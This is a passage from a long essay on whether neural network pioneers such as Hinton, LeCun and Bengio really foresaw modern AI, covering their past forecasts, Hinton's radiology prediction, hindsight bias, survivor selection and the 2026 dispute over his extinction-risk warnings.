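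A full count would have to cover those papers, the brochures of HNC and its competitors, the lectures of the chip designer Carver Mead, and the plans for the Japanese government's Real World Computing programme of the 1990s. Four is therefore a minimum. It also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the rule for inclusion leaves out successes. The same documents contain at least two predictions that came true by their dates, de Garis's million neurons and Jackel's bet that people would still be using neural networks in 2005.

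### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI in general. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with advanced AI, had gathered them from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year given 50 per cent odds if there was one. He classed 62 of the dated forecasts as coming from experts and 33 as coming from others, such as journalists and amateurs.

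The experts' predictions often differed by 50 years or more, and overall they were similar to those of non-experts. The most common prediction in both groups was that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, with 21 of the 62 experts (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 non-experts (39 per cent) choosing that range. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death.

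They also compared the expert forecasts with 15 that had already failed, and found a similar pattern of waiting times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A prediction made in 1980 for 2040 could not be among the 15, however poor its reasoning. Their general finding, that experts were not visibly better at forecasting than non-experts, is better supported. But the most common answer, "16 to 25 years", was not necessarily wrong for everyone who gave it. Someone who gave it in 2012 was predicting 2028 to 2037, which looks quite reasonable now.

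Armstrong and Sotala labelled forecasters only as experts or non-experts, so their paper doesn't show how many worked on neural networks. At least two of the people they cite, Schmidhuber and David Waltz, had done so. Armstrong and Sotala use Schmidhuber's Omega point as an example of a prediction that needs careful reading before anyone can test it. They credit Waltz, who worked at the computer maker Thinking Machines and sat on one of the DARPA panels, with a better method than most. Two people are too few to show whether neural network researchers did better or worse than the rest.

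The subject was also different, since most of the forecasts in the table above are about hardware and robots. Their deadlines were strikingly short. Armstrong and Sotala mention the suspicion that forecasters like dates about 20 years away because nobody can prove them wrong during their current career. Jackel, de Garis and the DARPA panels were overconfident, but they chose deadlines between one and six years away and so risked being proved wrong.

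### What did work in the 1990s

Neural networks had some commercial success in these decades. MIT Lincoln Laboratory examined 77 applications and found four in use. A program by the company Nestor judged loan applications about as well as the best human loan officer. GTE was installing a network to monitor a production line for fluorescent lights, and Intel sold a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words. The most successful application was a single-neuron adaptive equaliser that cleaned up the signal on nearly all long-distance telephone lines.

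Four out of 77 is a poor rate, but the study covered a field that had little money and had revived only a few years earlier. More successes followed. Nestor already had a network that read handwritten numbers on cheques when Popular Science wrote about it in 1989, and LeCun's cheque readers later handled a substantial share of American cheques. In 1992 HNC launched Falcon, which used neural networks to spot stolen credit cards from unusual spending, and it became a standard tool for banks. The company did far better from fraud detection than it had from neurocomputers. Synaptics, which Mead had co-founded to make brain-like chips, earned its money from laptop touchpads.

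Anyone who predicted in 1988 that neural networks would be doing valuable work within ten years was therefore right. These systems did narrow jobs for which a company already had thousands of examples, much like the niche the DARPA study had predicted. They gave little sign of what much larger networks would do, and most researchers left the field anyway.

### The same people on both sides

The neural network researchers whose predictions failed in this period included pioneers of the field and their colleagues. Widrow, whose study gave a date for hardware that proved wrong, had co-invented one of the first rules for training a neuron by reducing its error step by step, an idea that backpropagation extends to many layers. Jackel made his losing bet about theory while running the department at Bell Labs where LeCun built his convolutional networks. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who later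 shared a Turing Award for reinforcement learning, served on the DARPA panel on theory. Sejnowski and David Rumelhart, lead author on the backpropagation paper, spoke at its opening symposium.

John Hopfield told Popular Science that he wasn't sure feedforward networks were the best choice, because real brains are full of feedback, which makes them much more powerful. Convolutional networks and Transformers, which became the dominant designs, are both mostly feedforward.

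Hinton also made promises as a doctoral student in the 1970s, according to Galanos and Hinton (2024), the University of Edinburgh interview. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had recently lost faith in neural networks and kept urging him to drop them. Hinton would promise to switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't make them work in six months, then ask for another six months when the time was up. He said he was lucky not to have told Longuet-Higgins that "it's actually going to take 50 years".

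The promises don't belong in the table because they come from the wrong decade and from memory, and because Hinton was promising to change subject rather than predicting success. But he must have thought six months would sound believable. He and about 40 other researchers shared a computer with 64 kilobytes of main memory. AlexNet's weights alone, at four bytes each, would have needed more than 3,600 times as much.

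## How the reputation for foresight formed

The pioneers' forecasts from before 2015 are few and mixed, yet many people believe that these researchers foresaw modern AI. The reputation grew out of the fact that they worked on neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues did not. Journalists and prize-givers gradually retold that persistence as a correct prediction, which seemed natural to audiences who already knew the outcome.

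### From persistence to vision

Writers described Hinton's approach as a bet before anyone knew how it would turn out. In the winter 1984 issue of *The Wilson Quarterly*, Wright called it one that "some tout as the new wave in AI". He reported that some people were hopeful, but didn't say when the approach would work.

By 2019 neural networks had taken over speech and image recognition, and writers had a success to explain. That May, Nicholas Thompson, the editor of *Wired*, interviewed Hinton on stage at a Google event. In the transcript on VoiceTube, Thompson praises him for sticking with an idea that everybody else thought was bad, and asks why he was "so confident that you had found something important". This is still praise for persistence. A month later Communications of the ACM went further and called the three Turing Award winners heretics "who turned out to be right". The phrase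 doesn't specify what they were right about, so readers in 2019 might have thought of image recognition, while readers today will probably think of chatbots. By 2025 the Queen Elizabeth Prize was celebrating "engineering visionaries".

A more specific example is the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 2026 interview with Hinton for *Machine Learning*, a podcast series on the history of the field. The show notes mention Hinton's "early realization" that chips for video games were perfect for neural networks, but in the interview Hinton says that a former student, Rick Szeliski, told him this in about 2006. By his account, Hinton told about a thousand people at the main neural network conference in 2009 that they had to buy Nvidia's GPUs, which made programs run about 30 times faster. This was excellent advice, but it concerned hardware already on sale and included little about what the hardware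 would lead to.

Hinton also told Mitchell that he would be a billionaire if he had bought Nvidia shares in 2009. When Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever auctioned their small company to technology firms in 2012, they had no idea what it was worth and stopped the bidding at $44 million. This doesn't suggest that Hinton foresaw an industry worth trillions, but it is only weak evidence about what he expected, because scientists often neglect to profit from what they believe.

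### Old papers and their descendants

Once chatbots existed, people could also search old papers for precursors. Hinton's 1986 family-tree network came to be described as a "tiny language model", and Bengio's 2003 paper now reads like a plan for GPT if readers ignore its suggestions to add grammars and a database of word meanings. The technical links are real, but every successful machine has precursors, so finding one can't show that its inventor foresaw the later machine.

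A better test of foresight is what else the inventor was recommending at the time. Hinton told Mitchell that he had been a co-author of the *Parallel Distributed Processing* books, the 1986 volumes that made backpropagation famous, until just before they came out. He withdrew because he had decided that Boltzmann machines were the future and backpropagation was "a silly idea". "That was a mistake," he said. So the work that later readers treat as his great anticipation of modern AI used the method he then thought less promising.

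### Fischhoff's experiments

Hindsight bias explains why few readers notice the gap between a bet and a forecast. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave 100 students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, including the strengths and weaknesses of both sides. He divided the students into five groups of 20. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the others that a different one of four possible outcomes had happened. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

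| Outcome | Average estimate by students who were told no outcome | Average estimate by students who were told this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Being told of an outcome added between 15 and 23 percentage points to the probability students gave it, even though three of the four reports were false. It also changed which facts in the passage seemed important to them. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In a third, he asked them to estimate how other students who didn't know it had answered. Both groups still gave inflated probabilities, mostly without being aware that knowing the outcome had affected their answers.

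Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975), in *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, found the same thing in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probability of various results, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the same students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

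A pioneer who thinks back to 1990 is in much the same position, except that decades have passed and no one wrote down the original probability. A journalist who writes about that pioneer is like the students in the third experiment, who had to judge what other people knew. The comparison is limited because the students were reading about an obscure war, with no expertise and nothing at stake. The effect was also moderate, raising a one-in-three chance to slightly better than even. It could therefore exaggerate an expectation that a pioneer really held, but it is less likely to have created one from nothing.

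### Priority and foresight

Arguments over credit have added to the confusion. Schmidhuber has complained for years that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio receive credit for other people's inventions. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015), he objected that their *Nature* review left out early work such as Alexey Ivakhnenko's deep networks of 1965 and Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 method for calculating gradients, the core of backpropagation. He has a good case on several points of history. Hinton told Mitchell that several groups had invented backpropagation before his own group showed that it could learn useful representations.

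One of Schmidhuber's claims shows how priority can turn into a claim of foresight. In 1991 he described a network that programs a second network by changing its weights as it runs, which are known as fast weights. At each step the first network produces two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and updates the second network's table of weights W:

W ← W + vkᵀ

If the table starts at zero and the second network then receives a query q, its output is

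Wq = Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

This is a weighted sum of the values, with more weight on values whose keys match the query. It is the Transformer's attention formula without the exponentials and the division that makes the weights add up to one. Schmidhuber and two colleagues set out the equivalence in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* in 2021, and their mathematics is correct.

Schmidhuber has a strong claim to have published a relative of the Transformer in 1991, 26 years before the Transformer itself. But he offered the design as an alternative to recurrent networks and tried it on small artificial problems. He didn't say that a huge version trained on text would hold conversations. Calling the design an early Transformer applies a name that nobody had in 1991, and readers may then credit it with everything they now associate with that name. Hinton told Mitchell that he had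 used fast weights even earlier, in 1973, to make a small network perform recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. "I should say fast weights were invented by Schmidhuber in nineteen ninety, something," he added drily. As with Schmidhuber's design, the early date doesn't show what he expected the idea to lead to.

### An official history, written twice

The winning side in a scientific dispute also tells its history. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Mikel Olazaran used interviews with participants to study an earlier case. The official account was that Minsky and Papert had proved in 1969 that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran argued that the proofs left far more room for interpretation. They covered networks with one layer of adjustable weights, and Minsky and Papert only conjectured that more layers wouldn't help. Researchers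 on both sides already knew that simple perceptrons had limits, but they disagreed about whether those limits were a reason to stop working on neural networks.

In his account, the pessimistic reading became the official one because symbolic AI was establishing itself. Its supporters ran the leading laboratories and had most of the funding, and a proof that the rival approach had failed helped justify their position. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, their supporters rewrote the history, though the theorems had not changed. They now said that the book had dealt only with a simple case, that the field had overreacted, and that backpropagation had solved the problem.

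Olazaran wrote long before AlexNet, so applying his argument to the pioneers' present reputation is an inference, though the argument fits quite well. After 2012, neural network researchers had the laboratories and the money, and the story of a few believers who were right when everyone else was wrong became the standard introduction to the subject.

LeCun tells this story in his interview with Mitchell, but he also gives details that suggest the pioneers were less isolated than it implies. He says that a book Papert co-wrote killed the field in the late 1960s, but that Japanese researchers carried on and many Western ones kept doing the same work under other names. Bernard Widrow's branch became "adaptive filters", which LeCun considers essential to modems and mobile phones, and another became "statistical pattern recognition".

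### What Hinton and LeCun remember

Hinton claims much less foresight than his admirers credit him with. He told Mitchell that after 1986 he and his colleagues thought they had solved everything. They lacked data and computing power, he said, "not realizing that that was the main problem". He had said the same to Thompson seven years earlier. In the 1990s they blamed their algorithms and the goals they trained the networks to meet, and Hinton thought for a long time that using labels at all was the mistake. "It was just a question of scale," he said, "but we didn't really know that then."

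He concedes even more about language. He told Mitchell that the big companies didn't realise in 2012 that neural networks would work for it, "and nor really did we". He also told Thompson that in 2012 he wouldn't have believed a description of the next five years of progress in machine translation.

Hinton does not claim to have foreseen the ImageNet victory. He said that Sutskever saw that backpropagation would win the contest and pressed for the group to enter, while he himself "didn't really want to work on it". According to Hinton, LeCun also saw that a neural network could win, but couldn't persuade any of his students or postdocs to try.

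LeCun's recollections contradict the popular picture of unbroken persistence. When AT&T split up in 1996, the cheque-reading project ended, and he became a department head and decided to stop working on neural networks. For about five years he mostly worked on DjVu, a system for compressing scanned documents to send over the internet. His 1998 paper on document recognition, which contains the correct prediction about growing databases, appeared during this break because he and his co-authors took two years to write up work they had finished in 1996. He returned to neural networks in 2002.

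LeCun also describes the revival as a campaign. From about 2004, he, Hinton and Bengio used a Canadian research programme to rebuild a community around neural networks, with the stated aim of winning back the rest of the field. They adopted the name "deep learning" because people laughed at "neural nets". When the organisers of the main conference rejected their workshop in 2007, they held an unofficial one, and hundreds of people came. LeCun says the campaign took ten years and succeeded "beyond our wildest dreams". He calls it "a surprise" that the unsupervised pretraining they were all obsessed with turned out to be unnecessary.

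Hinton's admissions have stayed consistent for at least seven years, which makes them more credible. But they aren't quite against his interest, because a Nobel laureate loses little by admitting that he was once confused, and surprises make a story more enjoyable to tell.

In other cases, later recollections make the record look better than it was. Hinton told Mitchell that by about 2015 it was clear that neural networks "were going to do everything, including language". That agrees with his bold remarks to *The Guardian* in 2015, but not with the date of 2070 he gave for human-level AI that same year, or with his comment to Thompson in 2019 that abstract reasoning would be among the last things the networks learned. Calling the 1986 network a language model likewise makes a psychology experiment sound like an early prototype. He also recalled 104 training examples and eight tests, where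 the original paper had 100 and four. The mistake is trivial, but it is a reminder that he was speaking from memory about events forty years earlier.

Other pioneers' recollections also vary in how flattering they are. Ng's story about ignoring Bengio's advice on scale makes him look good, while Sutskever admitted to a weak assumption when he reviewed his 2014 talk.

### The radiologists

Hinton also has a reputation for poor foresight because of a forecast he made about radiologists. According to Data Skeptic, he made it at Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, a 2016 conference in Toronto. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run over the edge of the cliff. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years. He then added, "it might be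 ten years", which moved his deadline from late 2021 to late 2026. The forecast doesn't count towards the pioneers' score, which covers only predictions made before 2015.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected, though Sutton and Bengio were both there. *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, in The Decoder, reports that Sutton nods in the video. Gans separates the prediction, that AI would take over reading images, from the prescription, that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton's expertise covered the prediction, but the prescription also depended on what else radiologists do, who pays them and how many scans patients need.

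The recommendation was plainly wrong. The number of radiologists rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to American Medical Association figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chart 2. Total number of radiologists mainly providing patient care, 2000–19*. In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the economist Christoph Herpfer estimated that the number grew by about 10 per cent over the whole decade. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals took 130 days on average to fill a vacancy. Training programmes offered 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026 and filled 97.6 per cent of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

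If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists for five years, the United States would now have over 5,000 fewer of them, a loss of about one in seven. Because the training takes five or six years, the gap would have opened in the early 2020s and made the present shortage much worse.

His prediction about the technology was more accurate. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. A Stanford group that included Ng built it. But Gans, drawing on Mousa's essay, explains that most such programs look for one condition in one kind of image. A radiologist would need dozens of programs to cover an ordinary day's work, and reading images takes up only about a third of that day.

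By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. In September 2026 Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* reported that *Science* had published a general-purpose medical imaging model from Alibaba. The head of New York's public hospitals has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes and disputes this remark.

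The five-year version of Hinton's prediction failed. The ten-year version is harder to judge, because AI now beats radiologists at reading some kinds of images but hasn't clearly done so across everything they read, and Hinton didn't say which of the two he meant.

Hinton's explanations of his prediction about radiologists have become more detailed over time. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reported that in 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (June 2026), he gave two reasons for the error.

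One was demand for scans. The number of radiologists needed is the number of scans divided by the number each radiologist can read. If AI lets each of them read 50% more, a third of the jobs disappear, but only if the number of scans stays the same. If cheaper readings lead doctors to order 50% more scans, no jobs disappear. The economics is sound, but some of the demand had nothing to do with AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Americans have grown older and more have health insurance. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurers, also pay only when a licensed doctor makes the final reading.

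The other reason was that Hinton had based his idea of the profession on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and had found a job that involved only reading scans. He still thinks that AI will eventually read nearly all scans. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises another event, at which he said he was off by about a factor of three, which would move the date from 2021 to roughly 2031.

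His memory of the occasion is less reliable. He told Big Technology, "I didn't think that was a public statement I made ..." but the video shows otherwise. He may have said it twice, since he told Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, that he had said it at a hospital, where "it did not go down too well".

### A famous miss and a famous success

People have retold Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists as loosely as the success. Retellings soon left out the "ten years". *Geoffrey Hinton*, an entry in the online archive of failed predictions Boys Who Cried AI, gives 2021 as the only date. Many versions also turn his claim that AI would read images better than radiologists into a claim that the profession would vanish. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, November 2026) contrasts the forecast with a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco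 area, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who read the results.

Commentators also draw large conclusions from Hinton's radiology forecast. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) used the miss to argue against fears about AI in general. In the 2023 forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, one participant could name only the radiology forecast, although Hinton had by then been making public remarks about the future of neural networks for forty years.

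A single hit or miss chosen after the outcome is known reveals very little about a forecaster, because admirers can find hits and critics can find misses in nearly anyone's record. An excellent forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, has about a 99 per cent chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.8²⁰). A poor forecaster who is right only 40 per cent of the time is almost certain to have at least one hit in the same number of forecasts.

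The radiology forecast is in one respect better evidence than the famous success, because it has exact words, a deadline and a video. The success is mostly a research bet that other people later described as a forecast. The radiology forecast belongs in Hinton's record as a confident prediction with too early a date. On its own, though, it would suggest that he expects AI too soon, whereas he later decided that his 2070 date for human-level AI was too late.

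## What the record is evidence for

People usually cite Hinton's success with neural networks, or his mistake about radiologists, to argue for or against believing his predictions about AI's future. In 2026 the dispute is mostly about his warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The pioneers' record is relevant to that dispute, but it is much weaker evidence than either side claims.

### The argument for extra trust

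Written out in full, the argument for trusting the pioneers goes like this:

1. For decades most experts thought neural networks were a dead end, and the pioneers disagreed.
2. The pioneers were right.
3. People who are right when most experts are wrong probably have unusual insight and were not just lucky.
4. Insight into which approach would work is also insight into what AI will do next, when it will match people and how dangerous it will be.
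5. So the pioneers' views on AI's future deserve more weight than those of experts without such a record.

Hardly anyone now disputes that neural networks worked. The weaker parts of the argument for the pioneers' foresight are the assumptions that they weren't lucky and that their insight extends beyond the choice of approach.

Few people state the argument this fully. Today In History, a website that offers simulated conversations with famous people, comes close in its undated profile of Hinton, which says "He's been right about AI before. He hopes he's wrong now." More often the argument is implied. In May 2023 hundreds of experts signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Fortune (2023) noted that Hinton's name was at the top. The statement was 22 words long and gave no reasons, so its force came from its signatories. When the journalist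 Ezra Klein interviewed Jensen Huang of Nvidia in September 2026, he repeatedly asked how Huang could disagree with pioneers like Hinton, according to The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a post by the software engineer Bryan Cantrill.

### The argument from failed forecasts

Huang spent much of that month attacking predictions of doom. On 21 September, Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and questioned the motives of the pioneers who warn of one. Two days later, Scribner (2026) quoted him in *Enough predictions* as saying that such predictions "are hurtful". In a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), Huang also said he loved Hinton but hated his predictions. He brought up the radiologists and objected that no peer-reviewed research or mathematical model supported Hinton's estimate of a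 10% chance of human extinction.

Huang is right that the figure is a hunch, and Hinton agrees. The same report quotes Hinton as saying that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate but that nobody knows how to make a good one. He replied to Huang in an October interview with *The Guardian*, which DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* summarised. He put the risk over the next few decades at 10 to 20%, but said he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. He had made the same point in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he said, "I'm just sounding the alarm." Hinton is claiming much less with a warning of this kind than he would with a dated forecast, and his wrong prediction about radiologists does little to undermine it.

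Huang's 0% isn't based on a model either, and it is a far more confident claim than 10%. If Hinton's forecasts are unreliable, that removes one reason to believe in the danger, but it isn't evidence that there is no danger. Huang also made a successful bet when he opened Nvidia's chips to general computing, years before anyone knew what neural networks running on them would do. If a successful bet made someone an authority on AI's future, he and Hinton would both be authorities, even though they disagree completely.

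Cantrill's better objection was that Hinton was wrong about radiologists because he didn't know what they do all day, and that his claims about humanity's future also go far beyond the subject he knows. The technology critic Paris Marx made much the same argument on Disconnect after Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024, writing that being excellent at building AI models doesn't make someone the right person to ask about how those models affect society. One can accept this objection and still think Hinton had real insight into neural networks, just not insight that carries over to other subjects.

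### A hundred champions of unfashionable ideas

Suppose that 100 researchers each champion a different unfashionable idea. None of them has any special insight, and each has a 5% chance of turning out to be right. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and on average five do. Those who succeed can truthfully say that they were ridiculed for years and then proved right, and journalists will interview them rather than the researchers whose ideas failed.

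This is survivor selection. Jerker Denrell, who studies how people learn from success, made a similar point about business in a 2003 paper. *Forecasting Charlatans* (2011) quotes *The Boston Globe*'s summary of his point, that people who study only success stories come away with a vastly oversimplified idea of what success takes.

The seven pioneers also backed the same general idea, so its success vindicated all of them and doesn't count as seven separate successes. If the 100 researchers formed 20 camps of five, with one idea per camp, the chance of at least one success would fall to 64%. But each success would vindicate five outsiders at once, and they would seem to confirm one another's judgement.

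So the fact that somebody was right about an unpopular idea is almost no evidence of insight, because it was likely to happen anyway. The fact that a particular person was right is some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose now that 20% of the champions do have real insight, and that it raises their chance of success from 5% to 15%. Then

P(insight | success) = (0.20 × 0.15) / (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.07 ≈ 43%

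With 1,000 champions, 200 would have insight and 30 of those would succeed, while 40 of the other 800 would succeed by luck. A success therefore roughly doubles the probability that its owner had insight, but luck remains the more likely explanation. The result depends heavily on the inputs, all of which are invented:

| Champions with insight | Chance of success with insight | Chance of success without it | Successful champions who had insight |
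|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 43% |
| 5% | 15% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| 20% | 30% | 20% | 27% |
| 20% | 5% | 15% | 8% |

Even if insight guaranteed success, one success would raise the probability of insight only from 20% to 83%, assuming that people without insight succeed by luck 5% of the time. With the original inputs, a second, independent success would raise it from 43% to 69%.

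The real numbers are unknown, because nobody listed the unfashionable ideas of 1985 and tracked how they all turned out. But a 5% chance of success by luck is probably too low for neural networks. The brain is itself a network of fairly simple units that learns, so a sensible outsider in 1985 might have given the approach a 20% chance. If so, its success is weaker evidence that its backers had insight, as in the row where insight only raises the chance from 20% to 30%.

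### When a hit is a sign of poor judgement

The last row of the table makes the counterintuitive assumption that people with insight succeed less often. Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that this happens with predictions of extreme events. They supported the claim with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional economists.

Their explanation is that careful forecasters allow for noise in their evidence and so rarely predict anything extreme. People who rely on intuition and "overreact to signals", as Fang put it in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, make extreme predictions more often, so they are more likely to have predicted an extreme outcome that did occur.

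A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how strong the effect can be:

1. Let the outcome follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster receives a signal equal to the outcome plus noise of the same size.
2. Half of the variation in the signal is noise. A careful forecaster therefore predicts half of whatever the signal is, while an overreactor predicts all of it.
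3. Over many rounds, the average squared error is 0.5 for the careful forecaster and 1.0 for the overreactor.
4. Now suppose that the outcome is 2.5, which is rare, and count anyone who predicted at least 2 as having called it. The overreactor needs a signal of 2 and gets one 69% of the time. The careful forecaster needs a signal of 4 and gets one 7% of the time.

If the two types are equally common, about nine in ten of the people who predicted the event are overreactors, even though overreactors are worse forecasters.

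Denrell and Fang took their field data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of about 50 economists, from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted a prediction as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). The economists who were best at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), an interview with *Harvard Business Review*, Denrell described an analyst who had six extreme hits, more than anyone else. That analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, while the other experts' missed by 17.4%.

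Denrell also gave the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data. Sohn had predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low, and credited a visit to a Californian company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that the usual way of judging forecasters after a disaster has the same flaw. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster, who makes the best use of the available information, with an "extremist" who has the same information but always adds 2.5 to the forecast. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. When they counted only the largest 5% or so of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower,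 at 1.61 against 2.12, so judging forecasters only on disasters favours those who always predict one.

The rise of neural networks was also an extreme outcome, and people looked for those who had predicted it only after it happened. But the study of economists is an imperfect comparison. Denrell and Fang could compare each economist's correct and incorrect forecasts because the economists made many short-term forecasts of the same few quantities, whereas the pioneers made one very long-term bet and few forecasts. If the pioneers habitually overreacted, their other predictions should also have been extreme, but most weren't. The main exception is the radiology forecast. On human-level AI, Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Ng were too cautious.

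Denrell said that a win is weak evidence of skill in a field like stock trading, where results depend on many other things, but strong evidence in a sprint, where nobody qualifies without ability. Neural network research resembled both. The pioneers were plainly skilled, and tests such as digit recognition measured that skill often. But whether their approach would take over the field within their lifetimes also depended on video game chips and an enormous collection of labelled photographs, which other people produced for other reasons.

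The pioneers helped to make their prediction come true by inventing better networks and training the students who built AlexNet, whereas an economist's prediction doesn't change the inflation rate. Their success is therefore strong evidence that they were good at research, but much weaker evidence that they were good at prediction.

### From choosing an approach to dates and dangers

A pioneer with insight into neural networks may have no special skill at predicting when human-level AI will arrive or judging its dangers. Armstrong and Sotala collected psychologists' findings that experts do best at repetitive tasks that give quick feedback and can be broken into parts and analysed objectively, and do badly at unique tasks without feedback.

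By this standard, choosing a research method suits expert judgment fairly well. A researcher tries a design, measures its error within days or weeks, and tries another, hundreds of times over a career. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is less suitable, because it happens only once and a forecaster may wait decades to learn the answer. Judging the risk of extinction is less suitable still, because nobody has practice at it and nobody would survive an extinction to check the forecasts.

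The record of the seven pioneers shows no link between skill at choosing methods and skill at predicting dates. Ng was among the first to bet on larger networks but reportedly thought human-level AI was ridiculously far off, while Legg, whose dates look best so far, was wrong about which methods would matter. Seven people are too few to prove anything, so evidence from larger groups is useful.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts seemed to provide some evidence, but its result was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that their public data didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each prediction was justified. In that column, 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", the same number they had counted as experts. Schmidhuber and at least four other people were in both the expert and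 non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the actual occupation of the people who made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts clearly differ, although the data are sparse. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or because optimists are more likely to take up the subject. The corrected data don't show which group forecasts best, so they can't support the claim that expertise is useless for predicting when AI will arrive.

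Better evidence comes from the social sciences, where researchers have tested whether eminent people predict well in their own subjects. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort on a task. The academics did better than non-experts on most measures, but those with more citations or a higher rank were no more accurate than their colleagues. The average of all the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. The Forecasting Collaborative ran two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted trends in subjects they study, such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, the teams did no better than simple benchmarks.

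These studies suggest that fame in a field is a poor guide to forecasting skill, and that it is usually better to ask many experts than one famous one. In the pioneers' defense, asking many experts about neural networks in 1995 would have given the wrong answer. Averaged forecasts do well on questions like those in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, but they can fail badly when most of a field shares a mistaken assumption.

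### The laureates disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for much the same achievement, so if their record is a reason to trust them, it should be a reason to trust all three about equally. But Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while LeCun did not and has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. The other four pioneers are divided too. Sutskever and Legg signed, while Ng and Schmidhuber have publicly rejected such fears.

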